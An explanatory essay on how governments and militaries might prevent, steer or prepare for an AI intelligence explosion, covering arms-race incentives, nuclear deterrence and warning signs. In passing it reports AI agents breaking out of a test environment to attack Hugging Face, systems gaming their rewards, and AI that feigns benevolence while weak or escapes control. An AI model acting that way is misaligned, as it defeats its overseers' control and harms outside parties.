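# Military Responses to an Intelligence Explosion and the Dangers of an Arms Race

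## What an intelligence explosion is and who would respond to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor. In most accounts, it begins at or near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. If nothing interrupts it, it ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field.

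Governments have security as well as economic reasons to care about an intelligence explosion. A state whose AI improved itself while its rivals' AI did not might gain military superiority over them, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control might endanger every state. A country's national security establishment, meaning its armed forces, defence ministry, intelligence agencies and the political leaders who direct them, could try to prevent an intelligence explosion, take charge of it, or prepare for it.

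### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he added, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*, that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

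The date was wrong, but the argument depends instead on two assumptions, one of which is that AI can do AI research. Good built this into his definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. In practice, AI research includes writing code, choosing problems, running experiments and judging the results, and the parts that stay slow limit the overall pace. If a tenth of the work still takes people as long as it always did, research can go at most ten times faster, however quickly machines do the rest. Vinge allowed for this kind of failure. He wrote that if nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. On the other hand, an intelligence explosion may require a much less capable machine than Good supposed. According to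 TIME's 2025 report *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, people at the leading AI companies believe that an AI as smart as a human software engineer might be enough, because a company could run a million copies of it.

Good's other assumption is that the returns to research do not fall too fast. If, for example, each generation of AI made research 50% faster and the first took a year to build, the second would take eight months and the third a little over five. The tenth would arrive in just under three years, with research running at nearly 58 times its original pace. If each gain were instead half the size of the last (50%, then 25%, then 12.5%), research would never exceed about 2.4 times its original pace, however many generations followed. AI does all of the research in both cases, but only the first is an explosion, because the researchers get better at finding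 improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Good assumed the first case when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

In late 2026 AI does a large and growing share of AI research, by the developers' own count, but the work still depends on people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February, though people supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities,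 and Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. There is less evidence from outside the companies, and it is less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally posed the questions rejected both results. Overall trends don't look like runaway growth so far either. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly a straight line. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nonetheless wrote that month that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That may be true of the first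 assumption, but it does not yet settle the second.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

The US government's recent use of the term "Super Intelligence" can mislead readers of this subject. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434 (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). It told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one. As Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains, that definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people define, which would seem to include an email spam filter.

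The motive was presentation. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. But the new phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used it in the older sense when they introduced bills to ban "artificial superintelligence", which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

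The official meaning could still change. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can enact. Until Congress does, an official "Super Intelligence" programme is an AI programme, and its name is not evidence that anyone in government expects AI to surpass humans.

### Who advises, who decides

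Questions about what "the military" would do are really about several groups with different jobs. The armed services train and equip forces, tell leaders what force could achieve and what losses to expect, and carry out orders. The defence ministry sets budgets, buys equipment and turns policy into plans. Intelligence agencies find out how far a rival's AI development has progressed, and some of them also conduct covert operations. Political leaders decide whether to attack a rival's data centres, negotiate with its government, take over a laboratory at home or wait.

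American practice so far fits this division. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, started a classified planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. He told TIME that officials met in the White House Situation Room and simulated American and Chinese moves to see how a race might unfold. Sullivan, a civilian, convened the process, and the Department of Defense was one participant alongside the Departments of State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Four years later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is not a branch of the armed services. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names the Director of National Intelligence as its head and lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, all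 three of them civilians.

Advice still matters, since a leader with little time will probably choose among options that others have already drawn up. Clayton had stated his view publicly before he got the job. After a White House meeting with technology executives, he described a consensus that American leadership in AI "is the most important thing for national security", as The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* reported. An adviser who holds that view will tend to bring the president plans for speeding up AI development.

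The strongest sign that leaders make the difference is that the outlook changed so much with an election while the services stayed the same. Sullivan told TIME there was "a distinct possibility" that the darker view of AI risk was correct. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August 2025, told the magazine that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion "overblown and unlikely to happen". Ball was speaking of 2025, and the events of 2026 may have changed some minds.

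Much less is public about other countries, and no Chinese or allied account comparable to Sullivan's seems to be available. The choice would be political in China too, because the leader of the Communist Party also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces.

### Preventing, steering and preparing

Preventing means acting to stop or delay an intelligence explosion, by force against a rival or by agreement with one. Steering means using state power to decide who builds the most advanced AI at home, how, and for what. A government that steers mostly accepts that an intelligence explosion will happen and wants a say in who controls it. Preparing means building the warning systems, plans and resilience to cope with the consequences of an intelligence explosion that one does not control, without trying to prevent or steer it.

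These definitions depend on a government's purposes, which are often mixed or hidden. A rough test is whether the government would do the same thing if nobody believed an intelligence explosion was possible. If it would, the measure is ordinary policy, whatever its side effects.

A ban on exporting advanced chips does not strictly fit the definition of preventing, because it is neither force nor agreement. But it targets a rival's ability to develop AI, and a government that adopts it to hold off that rival's intelligence explosion is doing what the definition is meant to capture. The ban delays only the rival's explosion, not the one at home. The motive also needs checking each time. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan push in Congress for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, which grew out of anger at how the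 administration had policed sales to China. Lawmakers could want such controls for entirely conventional reasons. Whatever the motive, the rival will judge the ban by its effects. In a simulated AI race that TIME attended in Paris, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that they had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip plants are.

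An army that buys an AI system to plan its logistics or sort its satellite images is responding to AI only in a loose sense. The purchase fails the test because armies buy useful software anyway. It counts as preparing if the aim is to withstand what much more capable AI could do, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in military networks before an attacker's AI finds them. It counts as steering if the government uses the contract to decide which company may build the next system and under what conditions. Spending on military AI is therefore a poor measure of how seriously a state takes an intelligence explosion.

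A secret state project to build superintelligence is more clearly a case of steering, and an extreme one, because the state has decided to build the technology itself for its own purposes. It would not count as preparing, though officials might well call it that, because preparing concerns an explosion that one does not control, and the project is meant to give the state control. The project could also turn into preventing later on. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, two early writers on the subject, raised the possibility in 2011 that a power which gained a decisive advantage from early AI systems might use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

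One government can prepare, prevent and steer at the same time. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. The order's policy section (Federal Register, 2026) commits the government to hardening information systems against external threats, protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and cultivating advanced AI capabilities at home. Hardening systems is a form of preparing. Stopping theft slows a rival down, as export controls do, and so leans towards preventing. Cultivating capabilities at home is a light form of steering, since Trump also ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. If Ball's description still held, most of the officials who drafted the order did not have an intelligence explosion in mind. The order shows only that the three responses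 can coexist. They can also conflict, because a government that is visibly speeding up at home will find it harder to persuade a rival to slow down.

### Where the question came from

Doubts about whether states could prevent an intelligence explosion predate any publicly known government planning for one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, presented his essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, he wrote that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

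The argument is stronger because it applies to every advance, not only the last one. A government can end up building superintelligence without ever choosing to, simply by refusing each time to fall behind. The argument's weakness is its unstated premise that a ban can never bind all the competitors at once. A law in one country cannot, and critics of the Sanders and Casar bills make a similar complaint when they warn that slowing American development could weaken competitiveness. But the objection would not apply to an agreement that every capable state joined and could see the others keeping. Vinge gave no separate reason for thinking such an agreement impossible, and he wrote that people remain free to set the initial conditions, though he was unsure what the right nudge would be.

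Soldiers have reasoned as he did. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military or another part of the government might try to stop the creation of AI because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, because stopping it would only make a foreign power more likely to create AI first. Chalmers reported this informal conversation in a footnote in 2010, and cadets do not make such decisions, but it does show that the argument comes naturally to people trained to think about rivalry between states.

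By then, opponents of regulation had also argued that efforts to halt the spread of nuclear weapons had failed and that controls on AI would fail too. Shulman asked how far that comparison holds in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), which Tomasik credits to both Shulman and Armstrong. In April 2011, Shulman and Armstrong described three ways a race to an intelligence explosion would differ from the race for the atomic bomb.

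One is that small leads in research could produce large military gaps. They were concerned about the pace of invention rather than AI weapons such as drones, since a state that lags slightly in drones can still deter an attack with its nuclear arsenal. A state might launch what they called an "AI Manhattan Project", gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, and use that time to set off an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could then lag by many generations of technology. Leads of that length would not be unusual by nuclear standards. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had taken part in it. The size of the resulting advantage is open to dispute. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern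 War Institute, a research centre at West Point, accepts that superintelligence might overwhelm any enemy system but cautions that the nuclear comparison may exaggerate how immediate its effects would be.

Accidents are also more likely, and they would happen during development as well as in use. Manhattan Project scientists did consider whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that it almost certainly would not. History therefore offers little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a real chance of global catastrophe, a choice they might face with AI. A system could appear benevolent while it was weak and being tested, then do great harm once it had improved itself. Shulman and Armstrong thought that developers with plenty of time and central direction could very probably avoid this, but that a race might not allow enough time.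 Because everyone would share the danger but only the winner would get the prize, the states that took the risk least seriously would tend to take the lead.

Compliance with a treaty would also be harder to check. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable plants. In 2011 the two authors thought AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers across whole countries. Punishment would also be less certain, because a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful for sanctions to work. The argument about monitoring has aged the most, because the leading companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a team of programmers. However, hardware of that size may not always be necessary.

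Shulman and Armstrong concluded from these differences that states have more to gain from controlling AI by treaty than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. They presented this as a first analysis, based on theory and a single historical comparison. Vinge was probably right about the incentive to press ahead, but if the losers of a race could lose everything, and the winner could too in an accident, governments also have an unusually strong incentive to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

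## How much military advantage the leader would gain

The arguments for racing to superintelligence and for attacking a rival that seems about to reach it both assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the condition that the winner can keep that position indefinitely.

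A large but ordinary lead falls far short of a decisive advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of the United States and Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global risks. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States still cannot dictate terms on the matters Russian leaders care about most, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A state with a decisive advantage is almost certain to get its way but may still suffer heavy losses, for instance if the few enemy missiles it failed to destroy hit its cities. A state with an overwhelming advantage would suffer almost no losses.

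The argument that an intelligence explosion would give its leader a decisive advantage has four premises:

1. A small lead in AI becomes a large one once AI does the research.
2. The leader can quickly turn better AI into usable weapons.
3. Those weapons defeat existing defences, including nuclear retaliation.
4. The leader keeps control of its AI.

If the premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the conclusion would have only a 24% chance. They are not independent, however, because AI that improved very fast would probably be better at designing weapons and would also be harder to control.

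### How a small lead could grow

Suppose two countries improve their AI at the same pace, and one is six months ahead. The leader then automates its research and speeds it up tenfold, while its rival continues at the old pace. Over the next six months, the leader makes 60 months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes six. Including the original head start, the lead grows from six months to 60, or five years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had something like this in mind when he wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thought those months might separate AI at roughly human level from AI well above it.

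The five-year gap might not last long, though. By the end of the six months, the rival has reached the level at which the leader automated its research. If the rival can now automate its own research, it will reach each new level of capability six months after the leader did. The leader would have an enormous advantage over the rival at its current level, but would have to use that advantage within months.

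The sum looks quite different if the rival automates its own research only two months after the leader. It makes two months of progress at the old pace, then 40 in the remaining four months, for a total of 42. The lead at the end is 24 months instead of 60, and at the new pace the rival could cover that distance in less than two and a half months. (This assumes that the rival can automate with somewhat weaker AI than the leader had when it did so.)

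Theft could erase the lead. If the rival copies the leader's model after three months, the lead drops from 33 months to zero. A rival with as many chips as the leader then stays level. If it has only enough to do research at half the leader's speed, the lead grows back to 15 months by the end of the six months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that theft is a serious obstacle to any decisive advantage, since current security cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model. They add that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems without overwhelming one that is slightly behind. Delaney replies that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with the same models.

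All of these calculations assume a tenfold speed-up, but the real one could be much smaller. AI experiments run on a limited stock of chips, and if they take up half of all research time and can't be sped up, automating everything else would only double the pace. Six months of automated research would then widen the lead from six months to 12, which would be useful but not revolutionary.

The usual reply is that AI would also loosen these limits by getting more out of each experiment and designing better chips. Delaney thinks many orders of magnitude of improvement are still to come in algorithms and chip production. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise describes self-reinforcing cycles in software, chip quality and chip-making capacity. But chip plants take years to build, so a lead that grows within months has to come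 mostly from software. It is uncertain how far software could improve on a fixed number of chips, and the premise is plausible but not established.

### From better AI to usable weapons

A "wonder weapon" is a new capability that suddenly gives whoever has it first a decisive edge. Mitre (2025) used the term in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike". He treated the wider change in military power from armed forces adopting AGI at scale as a separate problem.

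His example is natural because a cyber weapon is mostly software, which the leader could copy as soon as it worked. But factories would have to build drones, sensors and missile interceptors, and soldiers would have to learn to use them.

The main objection to the idea that a lead in AI would bring a large military advantage is that armed forces take years to absorb the technology. For this reason, The Cipher Brief in 2026 called an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted operational use. They need clean data, secure systems, clear lines of authority and a way to fit into equipment not designed for them. For example, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the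 armed forces cannot build them into weapons or field equipment, and an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. The US Army announced a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works without a cloud connection, but it is still at an early stage.

A laboratory lead can still matter even if new weapons take years to field. If both sides take three years to field what their laboratories invent, a six-month lead in the laboratory will still be a six-month lead on the battlefield. The delay matters more when it differs between countries. If the leader takes three years and its rival takes two, the rival fields the weapon six months earlier. Long delays also give the other side time to notice what is coming and prepare for it.

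Karl Mueller, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. His paper appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

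Manufacturing could also hold the leader back. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that four things will determine military power: AI, training data, the capacity to make drones, and the political ability to use them. In December 2025 the US Defense Department published a plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. Ferguson puts that at about a twentieth of Ukrainian output, and he expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, though that figure seems to include civilian models. His essay is an opinion piece and sometimes polemical, but he is right that the country with the best AI may not be the one that can build the most weapons with it.

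*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes an "industrial explosion" that might solve this problem too, in which robot factories turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. But existing factories would have to make the first robots, and someone would have to find the land, power and materials. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through thousands of small decisions by people and organisations with conflicting interests. He suspects that AGI's most important military effect may be a far more efficient defence industry, and that achieving this would depend more on government than on AI.

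There is better evidence that war can shorten the delays. In Ukraine, according to Ferguson, drone makers work directly with front-line units and now release new versions within weeks. But Ukrainian engineers are improving cheap weapons against an enemy they fight every day, so they quickly find out what works. A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have no such practice.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

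A state deters nuclear attack by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that a rival could remove this capability in three ways. It could find and destroy every weapon at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the links between the country's leaders and their nuclear forces. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

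AI could help an attacker find hidden nuclear weapons. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and modern boats make very little noise, but AI might combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar into a usable track. Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can study, and AI that sorted them faster could greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to bomb.

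The Modern War Institute essay from West Point expects any decisive lead in finding weapons to be short-lived and hard to measure, because AI would speed up an old contest between hiders and finders and help both sides. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, for example, and faked images could mislead the systems that search satellite pictures. Both armies in Ukraine already use many decoys to make the enemy waste ammunition.

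Fearon is much more confident that deterrence would survive, because a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to work at once and nobody can rehearse it. An AI could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about a secretive and deceptive enemy, so neither the AI nor the leader it advised could know the real chance of success. The defender also has many cheap ways to make a strike harder. For example, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow.

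Missile defence has similar problems. An interceptor has to hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch, and decoys generally cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cited a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect defence would stop only missiles, and Fearon notes that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities beforehand or send them into ports on underwater drones.

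Command systems may be the weakest point, since AI is already changing cyber warfare. But a state can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks, and Fearon expects the effects of a cyberattack to be temporary. Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

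These two accounts mostly agree. If Fearon is right, a state that invests in hiding and protecting its weapons can be fairly sure of keeping its deterrent. If the West Point essay is right, the state will probably keep its deterrent too, but neither side will ever be sure who is ahead. The essay argues that this uncertainty could provoke an arms race, or could make leaders too unsure of success to strike first.

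More worryingly, an attacker might not need a perfect first strike. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that better tracking, more accurate missiles and better defences would reinforce one another, because a good defence makes an imperfect first strike easier to tolerate. Suppose a country has 300 warheads. If a first strike destroys 95% of them, 15 are left. If the attacker's missile defences then stop 80% of those, three get through. Three nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, but some strategists would see a real difference between losing a few cities and losing dozens. Winter-Levy says that American policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way, while most academics think this aim is pointless and dangerous.

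Whether such a gamble could ever look attractive depends on how likely it is to succeed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets this out in a simple formula. If π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the initial cost, the prize must be worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

for the attack to be worthwhile. Leaving the initial cost aside, a 90% chance of success means that the prize must be worth at least a ninth of the damage. At 50% it must be worth as much as the damage, and at 10% nine times as much. The formula is crude, because it treats every failure as equally bad, but it shows why Fearon's point about testing matters so much. Everything depends on π, and nobody can measure it. Lalwani asked whether a president would really believe an AI that claimed to know, with complete certainty, where all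 of China's nuclear weapons were.

For a race to AGI, however, the same paper assumes that the winner would dominate its rival completely and that the loser could not credibly retaliate. Since the model assumes this disputed point, it can show how states would behave if the leader gained a decisive advantage, but it provides no evidence that the leader would gain one.

Speed is probably the best reason to doubt that deterrence will hold. Countermeasures take time, and a fast enough intelligence explosion could open a gap before the defender closes it. A similar gap opened during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy, had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and were slow to adapt. The advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike. With AI, the defender might not even know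 it had a problem, because it couldn't see that its rival's software was getting more out of existing satellite images. But many countermeasures are simple. A country can cover its roads with netting, build decoys and drive its missile trucks faster without advanced AI of its own.

Some would say all of this underestimates superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics, no policy makes sense, because there is always another threat that nothing could stop. He admits he would not know what to do about an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He is right that governments cannot plan around unlimited powers, but Rendall and colleagues point out that being hard to imagine does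 not make a threat unlikely.

The evidence so far suggests that a well-prepared nuclear power would be very hard to disarm. A country without nuclear weapons lacks this protection, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take its territory. The leader might therefore dominate much of the world and still be unable to impose its will on Russia or China. Fearon writes that great-power conflicts before the nuclear age were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. Between nuclear powers they are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Better AI would make the leader stronger, but not necessarily more willing to accept that risk.

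### Whether the leader would control its AI

An AI that can defeat every other country might also be able to defeat the one that built it, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it could then take the dominant position itself. Current systems already knowingly break rules to earn the rewards their developers set, and developers often cannot tell why a system behaves well.

The leader could use part of its lead to check its system. Whether it can do this and still extend its lead depends on how far behind its rival really is. In the earlier example, suppose the leader spends the first two months on safety checks while research continues at the old pace, so that it makes 42 months of progress instead of 60. If the rival never automates its research, the leader still ends up 42 months ahead. If the rival automates after two months, the leader loses everything it would have gained and finishes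 with the same six-month lead it began with.

The value of the advantage also depends on who "the leader" is. A private laboratory could reach superintelligence before its government had any say in how to use it, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control AGI built by an American company. Government control could also be dangerous. Fearon argues that if AI gave its owner unlimited power, citizens could not hold even their own government to account and would have little reason to want it to win. A country would gain little from winning the race if its government could not direct the advantage or if a small group seized it.

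### Acting on a false belief

Even if one of these premises is false, governments may act as though all of them are true. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AGI to do than on what it can do. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may decide that its survival is at stake and consider a preventive attack, even if the rival's AI could not provide that advantage. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, it might even accept a risk of nuclear war.

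RAND researchers noticed a similar problem in 2017, when they held workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported their finding that even a modest improvement in tracking a country's missiles might badly undermine its sense of security. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

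Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost entirely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. This is one analyst's judgement, and there seems to be no public Chinese government assessment to check it against. He also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they keep that view, China may be slower to panic but also less prepared.

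A government that believes it has a decisive advantage does not always use it. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political limits, including leaders' doubts that the public would accept such an attack. But a rival cannot count on the same restraint and may take dangerous precautions. A country that fears for its deterrent might build more warheads, or give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch them in case an attack cuts off its leaders. These steps would make the country harder to disarm but also make an accidental launch more likely.

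Public boasting makes this worse. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to tone down their claims about AI "Wunderwaffen" (wonder weapons) because such claims could intensify nuclear competition. Lalwani gave similar advice about calls to race for advanced AI. President Trump has instead declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A foreign government could start preparing for the possibility that he will act on that belief without being sure he is right.

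## Preparing for an intelligence explosion

Preparing for an intelligence explosion requires less of a government than preventing or steering one. Preventing one requires a rival's consent or an attack on that rival, and steering one requires authority over companies at home. A government can prepare by itself, without deciding whether the leader of a race would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The argument for preparing has four premises: an intelligence explosion is likely enough to plan for, the government may fail to prevent or control one, some measures would reduce the harm in most versions of it, and those measures only work if taken in advance.

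The first two premises are modest. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from a Canadian think tank's workshop, concluded that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The third premise is harder to establish. No plan would help against the all-powerful AI that Fearon set aside, and if AI improved slowly, ministries could adapt without preparing in advance. Preparation is most useful if AI improves within months but still has to act through networks, factories and people.

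*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a strategy on this idea. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, develop counters to fast-changing enemy weapons, and keep its leaders' options open however AI develops. The paper presents this as an alternative to trying to win the race or slow it down.

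### Warning

Intelligence officers use the term "strategic warning" for learning of a developing danger early enough for leaders to act. The clearest warning signs of an intelligence explosion would appear inside the AI companies. AI would do a rising share of the research, new models would arrive more often, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance would fall faster. Outsiders would see weaker signs. For example, a company might move chips from serving customers to running experiments, or keep its best models to itself.

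Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Pentagon asking it to study whether AI could become good enough at AI research to cause "rapid capability amplification", whether this could give one side a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect that China was close to such amplification (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He suggested looking for secret data centres by tracking power, cooling, chip shipments and the pattern of facilities, and asked how China might hide these signs.

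These indicators mostly measure capacity. A satellite can help estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, but a data centre used to answer customers' questions can have the same chips and look the same from above as one used to automate research. American agencies would probably need a spy or access to a Chinese company's networks to find out how it was using a data centre. In the United States they would need the company's cooperation, which they cannot take for granted after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

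Public estimates of the US lead over China are also very rough. In May 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin put China 6 to 12 months behind, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). A range that wide is not much use for planning when a few months can decide how large a lead becomes. Slotkin also mentioned a classified briefing on the subject, so officials may know more.

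Even the developer might notice an explosion late. The two cases that illustrated Good's second assumption are identical for the first 20 months, although one has a 50% gain in every generation and the other has gains that halve each time. Then research runs at 2.25 times its original pace in the first case and about 1.9 times in the second. Over the next three months, the faster laboratory does only about five weeks' more work (at the original pace) than the slower one. Research is uneven enough that nobody could be sure which case they were in.

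But in the explosive case the tenth generation arrives in month 35. A government that needs a year to respond would have to decide by about month 23, just over three months after the first difference appears. If it waits for clear proof, it will probably respond too late.

Developers can also miss what their systems are doing now. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, an online library where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that takes a week to recognise an attack by its own systems might also be slow to notice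 a change in the pace of its research, although these agents were not improving themselves.

The armed forces have also been surprised, on a smaller scale. Army Cyber Command officials said in 2026 that threats they had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός στις ΗΠΑ*, which relayed an Axios report.

Governments should set several trigger points for action rather than wait for one unmistakable signal. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI "potentially unknowable". Each trigger point should lead to a step that would do little harm if the alarm proved false. For instance, a government might send its own testers to a company when AI does half of the company's research, and start emergency repairs to military networks if the pace of research doubled. False alarms about foreign laboratories are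 the most dangerous, because they could provoke a preventive attack.

### Contingency plans and resilience

Mitre began his Senate testimony by asking what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% in the field. A contingency plan would establish in advance whom the company should call, who tests the model, who can delay its release, which military systems to protect first and what to tell other governments. Jake Sullivan's classified planning under President Biden may have produced something like this, but nobody outside government can tell whether any of it survives.

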